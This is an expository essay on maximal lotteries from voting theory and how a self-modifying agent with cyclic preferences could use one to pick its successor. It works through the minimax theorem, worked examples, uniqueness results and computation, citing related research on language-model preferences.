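# Maximal lotteries as a way for an agent with cyclic preferences to choose its successor

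## Cyclic preferences and the choice of a successor

An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, usually rules this out by assumption. Its standard advice is to take the best available option, but a cycle has no best option. Voting theorists have long faced the same problem, since a majority can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a even when no individual voter's preferences are cyclic. One of their solutions is a weighted random draw called a maximal lottery. An agent that can rewrite itself could in principle use a maximal lottery to choose its successor.

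Suppose a software agent can rewrite itself in one of three ways, with results a, b and c. Each result is a *successor*, meaning the agent that exists after a self-modification, or that an agent builds to replace itself. An *option* is one specific successor, not a random choice among several. A *pairwise preference* is a preference between two options considered on their own. This agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Pairwise preferences that lead back to the starting option, as these do, form a *cycle*.

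Whatever this agent does, it can object to its own choice. If it becomes a, it has passed up c, which it prefers to a. If it becomes c, it has passed up b, and if it becomes b, it has passed up a. Staying as it is doesn't help either if it prefers all three to its present self.

An agent with an ordinary ranking avoids this problem because no available option beats the one at the top. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other in pairwise comparison a *Condorcet winner*. A weak Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other option. The three-way cycle has neither. A cycle only causes trouble at the top, though. If the agent preferred a fourth option d to a, b and c, it could choose d and ignore the cycle.

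The agent could also choose its successor at random. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over options, such as an equal chance of each. A definite option is a lottery that gives that option probability 1. If the agent compares lotteries in a particular way, a theorem about two-player games guarantees that there is at least one lottery to which it prefers no other lottery.

### How one agent comes to have a cycle

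An agent can have cyclic preferences without being confused. For example, it might judge its possible successors by speed, reliability, and fidelity to its present goals, and each criterion might rank them differently.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | a | b | c |
| Reliability | b | c | a |
| Fidelity | c | a | b |

An agent that prefers whichever of two options wins on more criteria will prefer a to b for speed and fidelity, b to c for speed and reliability, and c to a for reliability and fidelity, each by two criteria to one. Every criterion is *transitive*, meaning that if it puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. The combined preference is nevertheless a cycle. The agent could avoid the cycle by scoring each successor on a common scale and adding up the scores, since totals can always be ranked. But the agent may not know how much fidelity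 a given gain in speed is worth, which it would need to put the two on a common scale.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections; Condorcet later formalized it as a paradox. They apply it within a single system, suggesting that a language model resembles a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives that are each consistent and whose weighted combination produces the answer. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one noisy ranking did, though nobody has yet confirmed by other means that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models. The three rows of the table could likewise be three voting sub-agents within the agent choosing a successor.

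Even a single criterion can produce a cycle if outcomes are uncertain. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who wants whichever portfolio is more likely to outperform the other. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B yields $3 million for certain, and C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, but C beats A with probability 5/9. An agent that wanted whichever successor was more likely to perform better could have cyclic preferences for the same reason.

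Butler and Pogrebna also looked for cycles in individual people, using eleven sets of three small cash gambles. In one set, about 60% of participants chose in a cycle in the first round of questions and about 60% in the second, though only 34% did so both times. Chance is a poor explanation for the 60% rates, because a person who held the three rankings above and picked one at random for each question would complete the expected cycle only 8 times in 27, about 30%. But the experimenters had designed the gambles to encourage cycles, and in the other ten sets the rate ranged from 4% to 35%. Most researchers in the field still think genuine cycles are rare.

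Tests of whether language models have transitive preferences give mixed results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, each offering a chance of a prize. Five sets of five gambles, six question formats and ten random seeds produced 60,000 choices. Of 600 statistical tests, half for a single noisy ranking and half for a random mixture of rankings, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, all in models tuned for chat or for following instructions. A follow-up from the same group with newer models and harder questions, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single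 ranking and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings, which is weak support for the parliament picture. Reversing the order of the two moral violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Cycles are much rarer on some other subjects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios and found transitivity scores between 0.857 and a perfect 1. Both 2026 studies read the choice from a model's first token, with no reasoning beforehand, so they don't show what a model would prefer after deliberating.

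### Strength of preference and a running example

The direction of each preference is enough to define a cycle, but choosing sensible probabilities for a lottery takes more information. The *strength of preference* φ(x,y) is a number that is positive if the agent prefers x to y, zero if they tie, and equal to minus φ(y,x). For an agent that assigns each option a value u, φ(x,y) can simply be the difference u(x) − u(y). Going round any three options, the differences cancel:

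φ(a,b) + φ(b,c) + φ(c,a) = 0.

An agent whose φ is a difference of values cannot have a cycle of three preferences, because the three differences would all have to be positive and also add up to zero. If φ can take other forms, the agent can have a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes the same approach in language-model training. A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a cycle, so the paper uses a score for each pair of responses that changes sign when the two swap places.

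The running example is a cycle with unequal strengths:

φ(a,b) = 1, φ(b,c) = 1/3, φ(c,a) = 2/3.

These numbers can come from the three criteria. Suppose speed has a weight of 4/12, reliability 3/12 and fidelity 5/12, and the strength of each preference is the weight in favor minus the weight against. Then a is better than b on speed and fidelity, by 9/12 to 3/12, a margin of 1/2. b is better than c on speed and reliability, by 7/12 to 5/12, a margin of 1/6. c is better than a on reliability and fidelity, by 8/12 to 4/12, a margin of 1/3. Doubling all three margins gives the running example without changing the direction or relative strength of any preference. A strength of 1 therefore does not mean that the criteria are unanimous.

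With strengths available, the agent can compare its objections, which have strength 1 against b, 2/3 against a, and 1/3 against c. Picking c, the option with the weakest objection, is a workable rule, but the agent would be adding it to its preferences. It still prefers b to c, and nothing in φ makes a preference of strength 1/3 too small to act on.

### Whether an incoherent agent can settle the matter

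Perhaps the agent should first modify itself to remove the cycle. *Coherence arguments* support doing so. A *coherent agent* has preferences that amount to maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, and according to these arguments, any other agent is liable to give up things it values for nothing. An agent with a cycle, for instance, might pay a little for each swap around it and finish where it started, with less money. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, took the arguments to show a real pressure toward coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, sets conditions on that pressure. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, be able to change its own preferences, face a loss large enough to bother with, and be motivated to reform by the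 prospect of that loss.

The condition about motivation is the doubtful one. Grace asks whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Paying to go round the cycle looks wasteful, but the agent regarded each trade as an improvement, so it is unclear why it should reform because of one comparison and disregard the others. Grace gives the example of an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Through trades it does not mind making, this agent can get from almost any bundle of apples and money to almost any other, so by its own standards they are all equally good. It can then call a move either toward or away from coherence an improvement. Grace grants that slightly inconsistent people don't in practice treat everything as equal in value, and that they seem to grow more consistent with time, but wanted an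 argument that would also hold for minds quite unlike human ones.

One reply is that the agent can look back over several steps at once. After three paid swaps it holds what it started with and has less money, and it can see that this is worse in every respect. Speed, reliability and fidelity rank a, b and c differently, but all three can rank a with fewer resources below a with more. This seems right, and it gives the agent a good reason to stop going in circles. It doesn't determine where the agent should stop, because the three criteria don't all agree on how to rank any two of a, b and c.

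A related dispute concerns incomplete preferences, where an agent will not trade x for y or y for x. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent can rewrite itself to have more complete preferences and do strictly better even by its original ones. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against the claim that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies. Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, their argument doesn't obviously carry over to cyclic preferences. A cyclic agent already has a preference about every pair, and "better by its original preferences" has no clear meaning when those preferences are cyclic.

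An agent that decides to become coherent also faces its original problem again when it chooses which coherent agent to become. AI Impacts expects that a reformed agent will usually resemble its old self with less internal conflict. For example, a buyer who was indifferent to trading ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. A cycle has no such midpoint. The least drastic repair is to drop one of the three preferences, which leaves the ranking abc, bca or cab. Suppose that each coherent successor would bring about the option at the top of its ranking, and that the agent judges successors by what they bring about. Then it prefers the abc successor to the bca successor, the bca successor to the cab successor, and the cab successor to the abc successor. The cyclic agent has no utility function with which to judge its successors, whereas Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016)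 showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent that starts with a utility function, and uses it to judge the future, will keep it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the coherence arguments are weaker than AI researchers have tended to assume, and that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and limited benefits. If so, the agent may have to choose a successor while its own preferences are still cyclic. Another reply to Grace compares an agent in this position to someone playing rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can exploit any fixed favorite and the best strategy is to pick at random.

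Suppose the agent resorts to a random draw. Whether it has reached a verdict depends on what "verdict" means. It could mean a definite probability distribution, with exact chances for a, b and c that follow from the agent's preferences. It could mean a definite option, one successor that the agent then builds. Rolling any die would also produce an option, so ending up with one is no evidence that the agent's preferences selected it. Or a verdict could mean a choice that the agent will not want to reverse, which is much harder to get. If the draw selects b while the agent still has its old preferences, it prefers a to b with strength 1, so it has a motive to discard the result as long as it can still rewrite itself.

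## What a maximal lottery is and why one always exists

Giving a, b and c an equal chance looks like a fair way to settle a three-way cycle, but the agent in the running example would turn that lottery down before anyone drew from it. To see this, the agent needs a way to compare lotteries. Under the *sample-and-compare rule*, it imagines drawing one option from each of two lotteries independently, and averages the strength of preference between the two draws. If lottery p gives option x probability p(x), and lottery q gives option y probability q(y), then

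φ(p,q) = the sum of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x,y) over all pairs x, y.

The rule is an assumption about the agent, since its pairwise preferences don't require it to average. To compare getting a for certain with the equal-chance lottery, the agent averages over three equally likely outcomes. The lottery may produce a, which ties; b, to which the agent prefers a with strength 1; or c, which the agent prefers to a with strength 2/3. The average is (0 + 1 − 2/3)/3 = 1/9, so the agent prefers a to the lottery. By a similar sum, it also prefers c to the lottery with strength 1/9.

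A *maximal lottery* is a lottery p with φ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q, so the agent prefers no other lottery, and no definite option, to p. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes maximal lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners". On average, a maximal lottery beats or ties with every option.

To check that p is maximal, the agent only has to compare it with each definite option, even though there are infinitely many lotteries. φ(p,q) is an average of the numbers φ(p,y), weighted by the probabilities in q, so if every φ(p,y) is at least zero, φ(p,q) is too. With three successors, the agent makes three comparisons.

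The definition is easy to interpret when φ comes from votes or contests. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare language models. The paper defines φ(x,y) as the share of comparisons that x wins against y minus the share it loses. A model drawn from a maximal lottery then wins at least half the time on average against any other model or mixture of models.

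### The game behind the definition

To find out whether such a lottery exists, it helps to turn φ into a game. Two players, Row and Column, each write down an option without seeing what the other has written. If Row writes x and Column writes y, Column pays Row φ(x,y). A negative payment means that Row pays Column. For the running example the payments are:

| | Column writes a | Column writes b | Column writes c |
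|---|---|---|---|
| Row writes a | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Row writes b | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Row writes c | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one player wins the other loses. It is also *symmetric*, because both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Each entry in the table is therefore minus its mirror image across the diagonal, which makes the table a *skew-symmetric* matrix. If every preference in the cycle had strength 1, the game would be rock, paper, scissors.

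The players can also choose at random. If Row draws from p and Column from q, Row wins φ(p,q) on average, by the same calculation as in the sample-and-compare rule. So if Row plays a maximal lottery, Row does not lose on average, whatever Column does. *Probabilistic Voting Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the voting version, in which Alice and Bob each name a candidate. Alice's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers her candidate to Bob's, minus the probability that the voter prefers Bob's.

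Column's best reply to p is whatever the agent most strongly prefers to p, so guarding against Column means checking whether the agent itself prefers anything else to p. The agent has no real opponent when it chooses its successor, and this reasoning involves no pessimism about the outside world.

### From the minimax theorem to a maximal lottery

Suppose Row has to announce a choice before Column moves. If Row can only announce a definite option, Row's best choice is c, and Column replies with b and wins 1/3. If Column has to announce first, Column also does best with c, and Row wins 1/3, so the player who moves second has the advantage in both cases.

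Now let the player who goes first announce a lottery, revealing the probabilities but not the result of the draw. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the advantage of moving second then disappears. His *minimax theorem* covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, and for this one it states that

max over p of (min over q of φ(p,q)) = min over q of (max over p of φ(p,q)).

The left side is the most Row can guarantee when Row announces first, and the right side is what Row can get when Column announces first. Game theorists call this shared number the *value* of the game.

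The value can be nonzero if the game favors one side. *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory* (Brandl, 2018) gives an example in which Row chooses top, middle or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row's payoffs against left and right are 0 and 1 for top, 2 and 0 for middle, and 1 and −1 for bottom. Row averages 2/3 against either choice by playing top with probability 2/3 and middle with probability 1/3. Column can hold Row's average to at most 2/3 by playing left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3, so the value is 2/3.

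A symmetric game cannot favor either side. Let V be the value of the game with payoffs φ. Because φ(p,q) = −φ(q,p), the right-hand side of the theorem can be rewritten:

min over q of (max over p of φ(p,q)) = min over q of (max over p of −φ(q,p)) = −(max over q of (min over p of φ(q,p))).

The expression in the last pair of outer brackets is the left-hand side of the theorem with p and q swapped, so it equals V. The theorem then gives V = −V, so V = 0. Brandt (2022) proves the existence of maximal lotteries this way in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*.

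Some lottery p gives Row the best guarantee available, which is V = 0. The smallest value of φ(p,q) over all lotteries q is therefore zero. So φ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every q, which means p is a maximal lottery by definition.

### A direct argument from the agent's objections

The agent can also reach this conclusion without the minimax theorem, by asking how to reduce its objections to a lottery p. For each option y that the agent prefers to p, let r(y) be the strength of that preference, φ(y,p). For every other option, let r(y) be zero. Let D(p) be the sum of the squares of all the r(y). Then D(p) is zero exactly when p is maximal.

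With finitely many options, D changes smoothly as the probabilities change, and some lottery makes it as small as possible. Suppose that at this lottery p the total were still above zero. Let q be the lottery that gives each option a probability proportional to r(y), so that the strongest objections get the most weight. Shift p slightly toward q, replacing it with (1 − ε)p + εq for a small ε. For small ε, the change in D is approximately

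2ε × (the sum of r(y)φ(y,q) − the sum of r(y)φ(y,p)).

The sum containing q is a multiple of φ(q,q), which is zero because every lottery ties with itself. The sum containing p is D(p), because φ(y,p) equals r(y) wherever r(y) is above zero. D therefore falls by about 2ε × D(p). But p already has the smallest possible D, so that value must be zero, and a maximal lottery exists.

In the running example, suppose the agent starts with c for certain. Its only objection is that it prefers b, with strength 1/3. If it moves 2/5 of the probability from c to b, that objection shrinks to 1/5, and no new one appears because the agent is now indifferent between a and the lottery. If it moved any more probability to b, it would prefer a to the lottery, so a would need some probability too.

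Proving that every symmetric game has a maximal lottery is not much easier than proving von Neumann's minimax theorem for all two-player zero-sum games. Brandl shows that the general theorem follows from the symmetric case, using a construction that David Gale and colleagues published in 1950. The construction turns any two-player zero-sum game into a symmetric one where each player may take Row's side, take Column's side or hedge, and these three choices beat one another in a cycle.

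Both arguments require a finite number of options. Suppose the agent could build a successor of any whole-number speed, and always preferred the faster of two successors with strength 1. For any lottery over speeds, there is some speed that the lottery has less than an even chance of reaching, and the agent prefers that speed to the lottery. So no maximal lottery exists, even though these preferences contain no cycle. An agent with a fixed amount of memory does not have this problem, because only finitely many programs fit in its memory. The agent must also be able to use any probabilities, which it cannot do without a source of randomness.

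### Solving the running example

Write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for the three probabilities. Each column of the payoff table gives one condition for the lottery to be maximal:

- against a: (2/3)p(c) − p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: p(a) − (1/3)p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: (1/3)p(b) − (2/3)p(a) ≥ 0

Together, these conditions form a chain: p(b) ≤ (2/3)p(c) ≤ 2p(a) ≤ p(b). The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every "≤" in it must be an equality. Then p(b) is twice p(a), and p(c) is three times p(a). Since the probabilities add up to 1,

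p = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).

Brandt solves the same matrix and obtains the same lottery. To check the answer, multiply each payoff by the probability of its row and add up each column:

| Compared with | Part from a | Part from b | Part from c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| b | 1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| c | −1/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers none of the three successors to the lottery.

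The same steps work for any three-way cycle. Suppose φ(a,b), φ(b,c) and φ(c,a) are all positive. For a to tie with the lottery, its advantage over b has to balance its disadvantage against c:

φ(a,b) × p(b) = φ(c,a) × p(c).

The conditions for b and c have the same form, and all three hold when

p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = φ(b,c) : φ(c,a) : φ(a,b).

Each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the contest between the other two. In the running example, the strengths on the right are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives the lottery above. If all three strengths are equal, every option gets 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors.

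Option c has a large share because the agent strongly prefers a to b. If the lottery often produces b, the agent would rather have a for certain, unless c also comes up often enough to compensate, since c is the only option the agent prefers to a. A's win of strength 1 over b balances its loss of strength 2/3 to c when c is one and a half times as likely as b. The probability of a doesn't affect this comparison, because a ties with itself.

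The formula is even simpler with the margins before doubling, which are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. These add up to 1, so they are the probabilities of c, a and b. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* gets the same lottery from an election in which 4 voters rank the candidates abc, 3 rank them bca and 5 rank them cab. The three groups of voters correspond to speed, reliability and fidelity, with the same relative weights.

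### The lottery ties with everything it may produce

All three totals in the check were exactly zero, although the definition only requires that they not be negative. A lottery's *support* is the set of options to which it gives positive probability. Every option in the support of a maximal lottery ties with the lottery, so the zeros are not specific to this example.

The proof starts from the fact that any lottery ties with itself, so φ(p,p) = 0. Write this out as an average over the options that p may produce:

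the sum of p(x) × φ(x,p) over all x in the support = 0.

Since p is maximal, the agent prefers no option to it, so no φ(x,p) is positive. Every p(x) in the sum is positive, so if any φ(x,p) in the sum were negative, the total would be negative rather than zero. Therefore φ(x,p) = 0 for every x in the support.

The agent is thus indifferent between the lottery and each of a, b and c, while it still prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Its indifference is therefore intransitive, as its preference is. The agent prefers nothing to the maximal lottery, but it also does not prefer the lottery to any successor the lottery may select.

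The agent doesn't prefer the maximal lottery p to the equal-chance lottery q, which gives each successor a probability of 1/3, either. Since p ties with a, b and c separately, it also ties with every mixture of them, so φ(p,q) = 0. But the agent prefers a to the equal-chance lottery, while it prefers no successor or lottery to the maximal one. Choosing a maximal lottery for this reason means caring about whether the agent prefers any alternative to it, rather than how many alternatives it beats.

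An option outside the support may lose to the maximal lottery rather than tie with it. Add a fourth successor d, and suppose the agent prefers d to a, b to d and c to d, each with strength 1/2. Against d, the old lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) scores −1/12 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 1/3. The agent prefers the lottery to d, so the old lottery, with probability zero for d, is still maximal. A maximal lottery can therefore exclude an option, here d, that the agent prefers to one it includes, here a.

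### When the agent has no need to randomize

Suppose the agent does have a Condorcet winner w. Then w must get probability 1. For any lottery p,

φ(w,p) = the sum of p(y) × φ(w,y) over every option y other than w.

Every φ(w,y) in this sum is positive, so if p gives any probability to another option, the sum is positive and the agent prefers w to p. Such a p is not maximal. The lottery that chooses w for certain is maximal because w beats every other option, so it is the only maximal lottery. An agent with an ordinary ranking and a single best option will therefore choose that option, just as it would without lotteries.

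If an option beats or ties with every other option, it is a weak Condorcet winner, and choosing it for certain is also a maximal lottery, though its ties may allow other maximal lotteries. The agent has to randomize only when there is no such option.

Such cases may be uncommon. When Khalaf and colleagues computed a maximal lottery over a set of language models, using votes from the public leaderboard LMArena, it gave probability 1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite strong evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. They also report simulations with 15 voters in which the probability of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three candidates to 59% with fifty. An agent that can rewrite itself may have far more than fifty possible successors. If its criteria disagree in roughly the way those simulated voters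 did, it would need to randomize fairly often. But an agent's criteria might agree much more or much less than voters do, and we can't tell which from election data.

### Computing a maximal lottery

Three options can be solved by hand, but larger problems call for *linear programming*, a standard method for making a linear expression as large as possible subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities p(x) and a number v, which stands for Row's guarantee. The program is to make v as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

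- φ(p,y) ≥ v for every option y
- p(x) ≥ 0 for every option x
- the probabilities add up to 1

The largest possible v is always zero, since that is the value of the game. Any p that achieves it is a maximal lottery. For a thousand possible successors, the program has a thousand comparisons to satisfy, and writing them down requires 499,500 strengths of preference, one for each pair of successors. Collecting those strengths could well take longer than solving the program.

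The time needed to solve a linear program grows only as a power of its size, so large cases remain practical. Brandt adds that computing maximal lotteries is among the hardest problems with this property. Computer scientists generally expect that splitting the work among many processors cannot dramatically speed up such problems. Checking a proposed answer is much easier, because the agent only has to compute one weighted sum for each option, as in the table above, and see that none is negative.

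Knowing the support in advance would also make a maximal lottery easier to find. Every option in the support must tie with the lottery, scoring exactly zero against it, so equations replace inequalities. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses this tie to simplify the search.

Sometimes there are too many options to list. A language model, for example, can give far more responses to a prompt than anyone could compare in pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for this situation, called Nash learning from human feedback. It uses a model of people's pairwise preferences as the payoff in a game between *policies*, or rules for producing responses. Developers train the language model against opponents generated from its own successive versions, and it moves toward the equilibrium of the game. With one fixed prompt, finitely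 many responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, that equilibrium is a maximal lottery. An agent choosing among all programs of a certain length would probably also have to use an approximation, and the guarantee that it has no objection would then be approximate too.

### How the idea developed

Émile Borel studied symmetric zero-sum games in 1921, and according to Brandt, his first paper on game theory dealt only with these games. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that every such game has a solution, but several decades passed before anyone used it to resolve voting cycles.

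Germain Kreweras, another French mathematician, did so in a paper published in 1965. His version considered only who won each pairwise contest, not the margin. In the running example, it would treat all three preferences as equally strong and give each successor a probability of 1/3. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, proposed a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery" and gave axioms to justify it. The term "maximal lottery" also comes from that paper.

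Other researchers have repeatedly found the same solution independently. In voting theory, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover called it the "game theory procedure" in 1992, and Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen called it the "game theory method" in 2010. Machine-learning researchers studying how a system can learn from pairwise comparisons found it in 2015 and named it the *von Neumann winner*. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues used it under the name *Nash averaging* to evaluate game-playing programs, whose wins and losses can also form cycles. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same equilibrium for preferences pooled from a population.

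In most of this work φ summarizes many voters, judges or matches. Fishburn was also developing a theory of individual choice in which one person's preferences may be cyclic. Brandl credits him with observing, in another 1984 paper, that the minimax theorem guarantees such a person an unbeaten lottery over any finite set of options. An agent choosing its own successor needs this individual version of the result.

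## When the lottery is unique and what its probabilities depend on

An agent's preferences determine the exact probabilities of a, b and c only if there is just one maximal lottery. The minimax theorem guarantees at least one. Dutta and Laslier's *Comparison functions and choice correspondences* gives the simplest case with more than one, a pair of options that tie. Every mixture of the two ties with every other mixture, so all of them are maximal and φ gives the agent no reason to pick one set of probabilities over another.

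An agent has either one maximal lottery or infinitely many. If two different lotteries p and q are both maximal, every mixture of them is maximal too, because its score against each option is an average of their two scores, which are both at least zero. The running example has one maximal lottery, because only (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) meets its three conditions.

### Uniqueness when only directions count

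Suppose the agent ignores the strength of its preferences, so that φ(x,y) is 1 if it prefers x to y and −1 if it prefers y to x. If no two options tie, there is exactly one maximal lottery, however many options there are. Brandt credits the result to Fisher and Ryan in 1992 and, independently, to Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in 1993. Thananopavarn (2024), in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*, proves it using little more than facts about odd and even numbers. The argument below is that proof, slightly rearranged.

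We can write a lottery's probabilities as whole-number shares of a total N, with no common factor. For example, (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) becomes shares of 1, 2 and 3 out of 6. Suppose the lottery draws only from a set S, and every option in S ties with it. Then for any y in S, the options that beat y have the same combined share as the options that y beats, so the shares of the two groups add up to an even number. Adding y's own share gives N, so y's share is even if N is even and odd if N is odd. If N were even, all the shares would be even and would have 2 as a common factor. N is therefore odd, and so is every share in S. No option in S can have a share of zero, because zero is even.

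Now suppose p and q are two different maximal lotteries, and let S contain every option that either may produce. Neither lottery beats the other, so φ(p,q) = 0. By the same reasoning that showed a maximal lottery ties with its own support, each of the two also ties with the other's support. Every option in S therefore ties with both p and q. Start at p and move in a straight line through q and beyond, until some option's probability reaches zero. Every option in S still ties with the lottery at that point, but one of them has a share of zero, which is impossible. (The shares can be whole numbers because the conditions on p have whole-number coefficients. If there were two maximal lotteries, there would be two with fractions as probabilities.)

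The argument also works if the strengths are odd whole numbers of any size, since multiplying a share by an odd number doesn't change whether it is odd or even. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton proved this more general result in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (1997). It covers majority margins whenever an odd number of voters rank the options without ties, and it would cover an agent with three or five equally weighted criteria. It doesn't cover the running example, whose strengths are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2, but the lottery there is unique anyway.

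### Uniqueness for almost every set of strengths

For strengths in general, Brandt reports that the tables with more than one maximal lottery have measure zero. If someone drew the strengths at random from a continuous distribution, the maximal lottery would be unique with probability 1. The reason, which Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, gives in the course of a proof, is that non-uniqueness requires an exact equation to hold among the strengths for some even number of options. For two options, the equation says that they tie. For four options w, x, y and z, it is

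φ(w,x)φ(y,z) − φ(w,y)φ(x,z) + φ(w,z)φ(x,y) = 0.

With four options, the lottery can fail to be unique even if no two options tie. Suppose the running example gains a fourth successor d, and the agent prefers a to d, b to d and d to c, each with strength 1. The original lottery scores 1/6 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 0 against d, so it is still maximal. A second lottery, with probability 3/8 for a, 3/8 for c and 1/4 for d, also ties with all four options, and so does every mixture of the two lotteries. If φ(d,c) is slightly below 1, only the original lottery is maximal. If φ(d,c) is slightly above 1, the only maximal lottery is close to the second one. The probability of b therefore drops from 1/3 to 0 as φ(d,c) rises past 1, even though no preference changes direction.

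An agent's strengths may well satisfy such equations exactly, because they need not come from a continuous distribution. If an agent compares successors on four equally weighted criteria, two successors tie whenever each wins on two. Uniqueness for almost every set of strengths is therefore less reassuring for an agent that counts a few criteria than for one whose strengths come from fine-grained measurements.

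### Ties and jumps

The running example shows the effect of a tie if we fix φ(a,b) = 1 and φ(b,c) = 1/3 and vary φ(c,a), the strength of the preference for c over a. By the three-option formula, the maximal lottery is proportional to (1/3, φ(c,a), 1) as long as φ(c,a) is positive.

| φ(c,a) | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
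| 1/30 | 10/41 | 1/41 | 30/41 |
| 0 | anything from 1/4 to 1 | 0 | the rest |
| below 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As φ(c,a) falls toward zero, the lottery approaches (1/4, 0, 3/4). Just below zero, the agent prefers a to both b and c and chooses it with certainty. A tiny change in one preference therefore takes the probability of c from nearly 3/4 to zero. When φ(c,a) is exactly zero, b must have probability zero, since otherwise the agent would prefer a to the lottery. The agent must also not prefer b to the lottery, which requires p(a) ≥ (1/3)p(c), so every mixture of a and c with p(a) ≥ 1/4 is maximal.

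Between the first two rows, the probability of c falls from 3/5 to 1/2 even though the agent's preference for c over a grows from 1/3 to 2/3. The lottery must now give more probability to b, the only option the agent prefers to c. The probability of a falls in the same proportion as that of c, so c stays three times as likely as a. This fits a general rule that Brandt reports: strengthening the preference for x over y never lowers the probability of x relative to that of y.

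The probabilities jump only where the maximal lottery is not unique. If the strengths and their maximal lotteries both approach limits, the limiting lottery is maximal for the limiting strengths. Both (1/4, 0, 3/4) and (1, 0, 0) must therefore be maximal at the tie.

An agent that computes its lottery from slightly wrong strengths may get very different probabilities from the correct ones, but its strongest objection to the lottery will still be slight. This is because φ(p,q) is an average of strengths, so if no strength is off by more than δ, no φ(p,q) is either. Khalaf and colleagues use this bound in one of their proofs.

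An agent at an exact tie still needs a way to choose among the maximal lotteries. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, suggests scoring them by a randomly chosen linear function of their probabilities and taking the one with the highest score. In the table's tied case, the highest score almost always goes to one of the two extremes, (1/4, 0, 3/4) or (1, 0, 0). If both are equally likely, a has an overall chance of 5/8. That figure comes from the tie-breaking rule, since the agent's preferences are equally compatible with 1/4 or 1.

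### How many options get a chance

A unique maximal lottery always gives positive probability to an odd number of options. With 21 possible successors, that can be any odd number from 1 to 21.

Brandl calculates how likely each set of options is to be the support when strengths are random, assuming that the lottery is unique with probability 1 and that reversing every preference between one group of options and the rest doesn't change how likely a table is. Independent strengths from a normal distribution centered on zero meet both conditions. Every set with an odd number of options is then equally likely to be the support. Three options have four such sets, so there is a 3/4 chance of a Condorcet winner and a 1/4 chance that all three options have positive probability. With 21 options, only 21 of the 1,048,576 such sets contain a single option, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is about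 1 in 50,000. On average, half of the 21 options have positive probability.

Preferences that come from rankings give much smaller supports. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, simulated elections in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings was equally likely. With 21 options and 501 voters, the average support was 2.87 options, and 30.9% of elections had a Condorcet winner. With five voters, 41.7% did. Models of this kind are known to produce fewer Condorcet winners than real elections, so supports are probably even smaller in practice.

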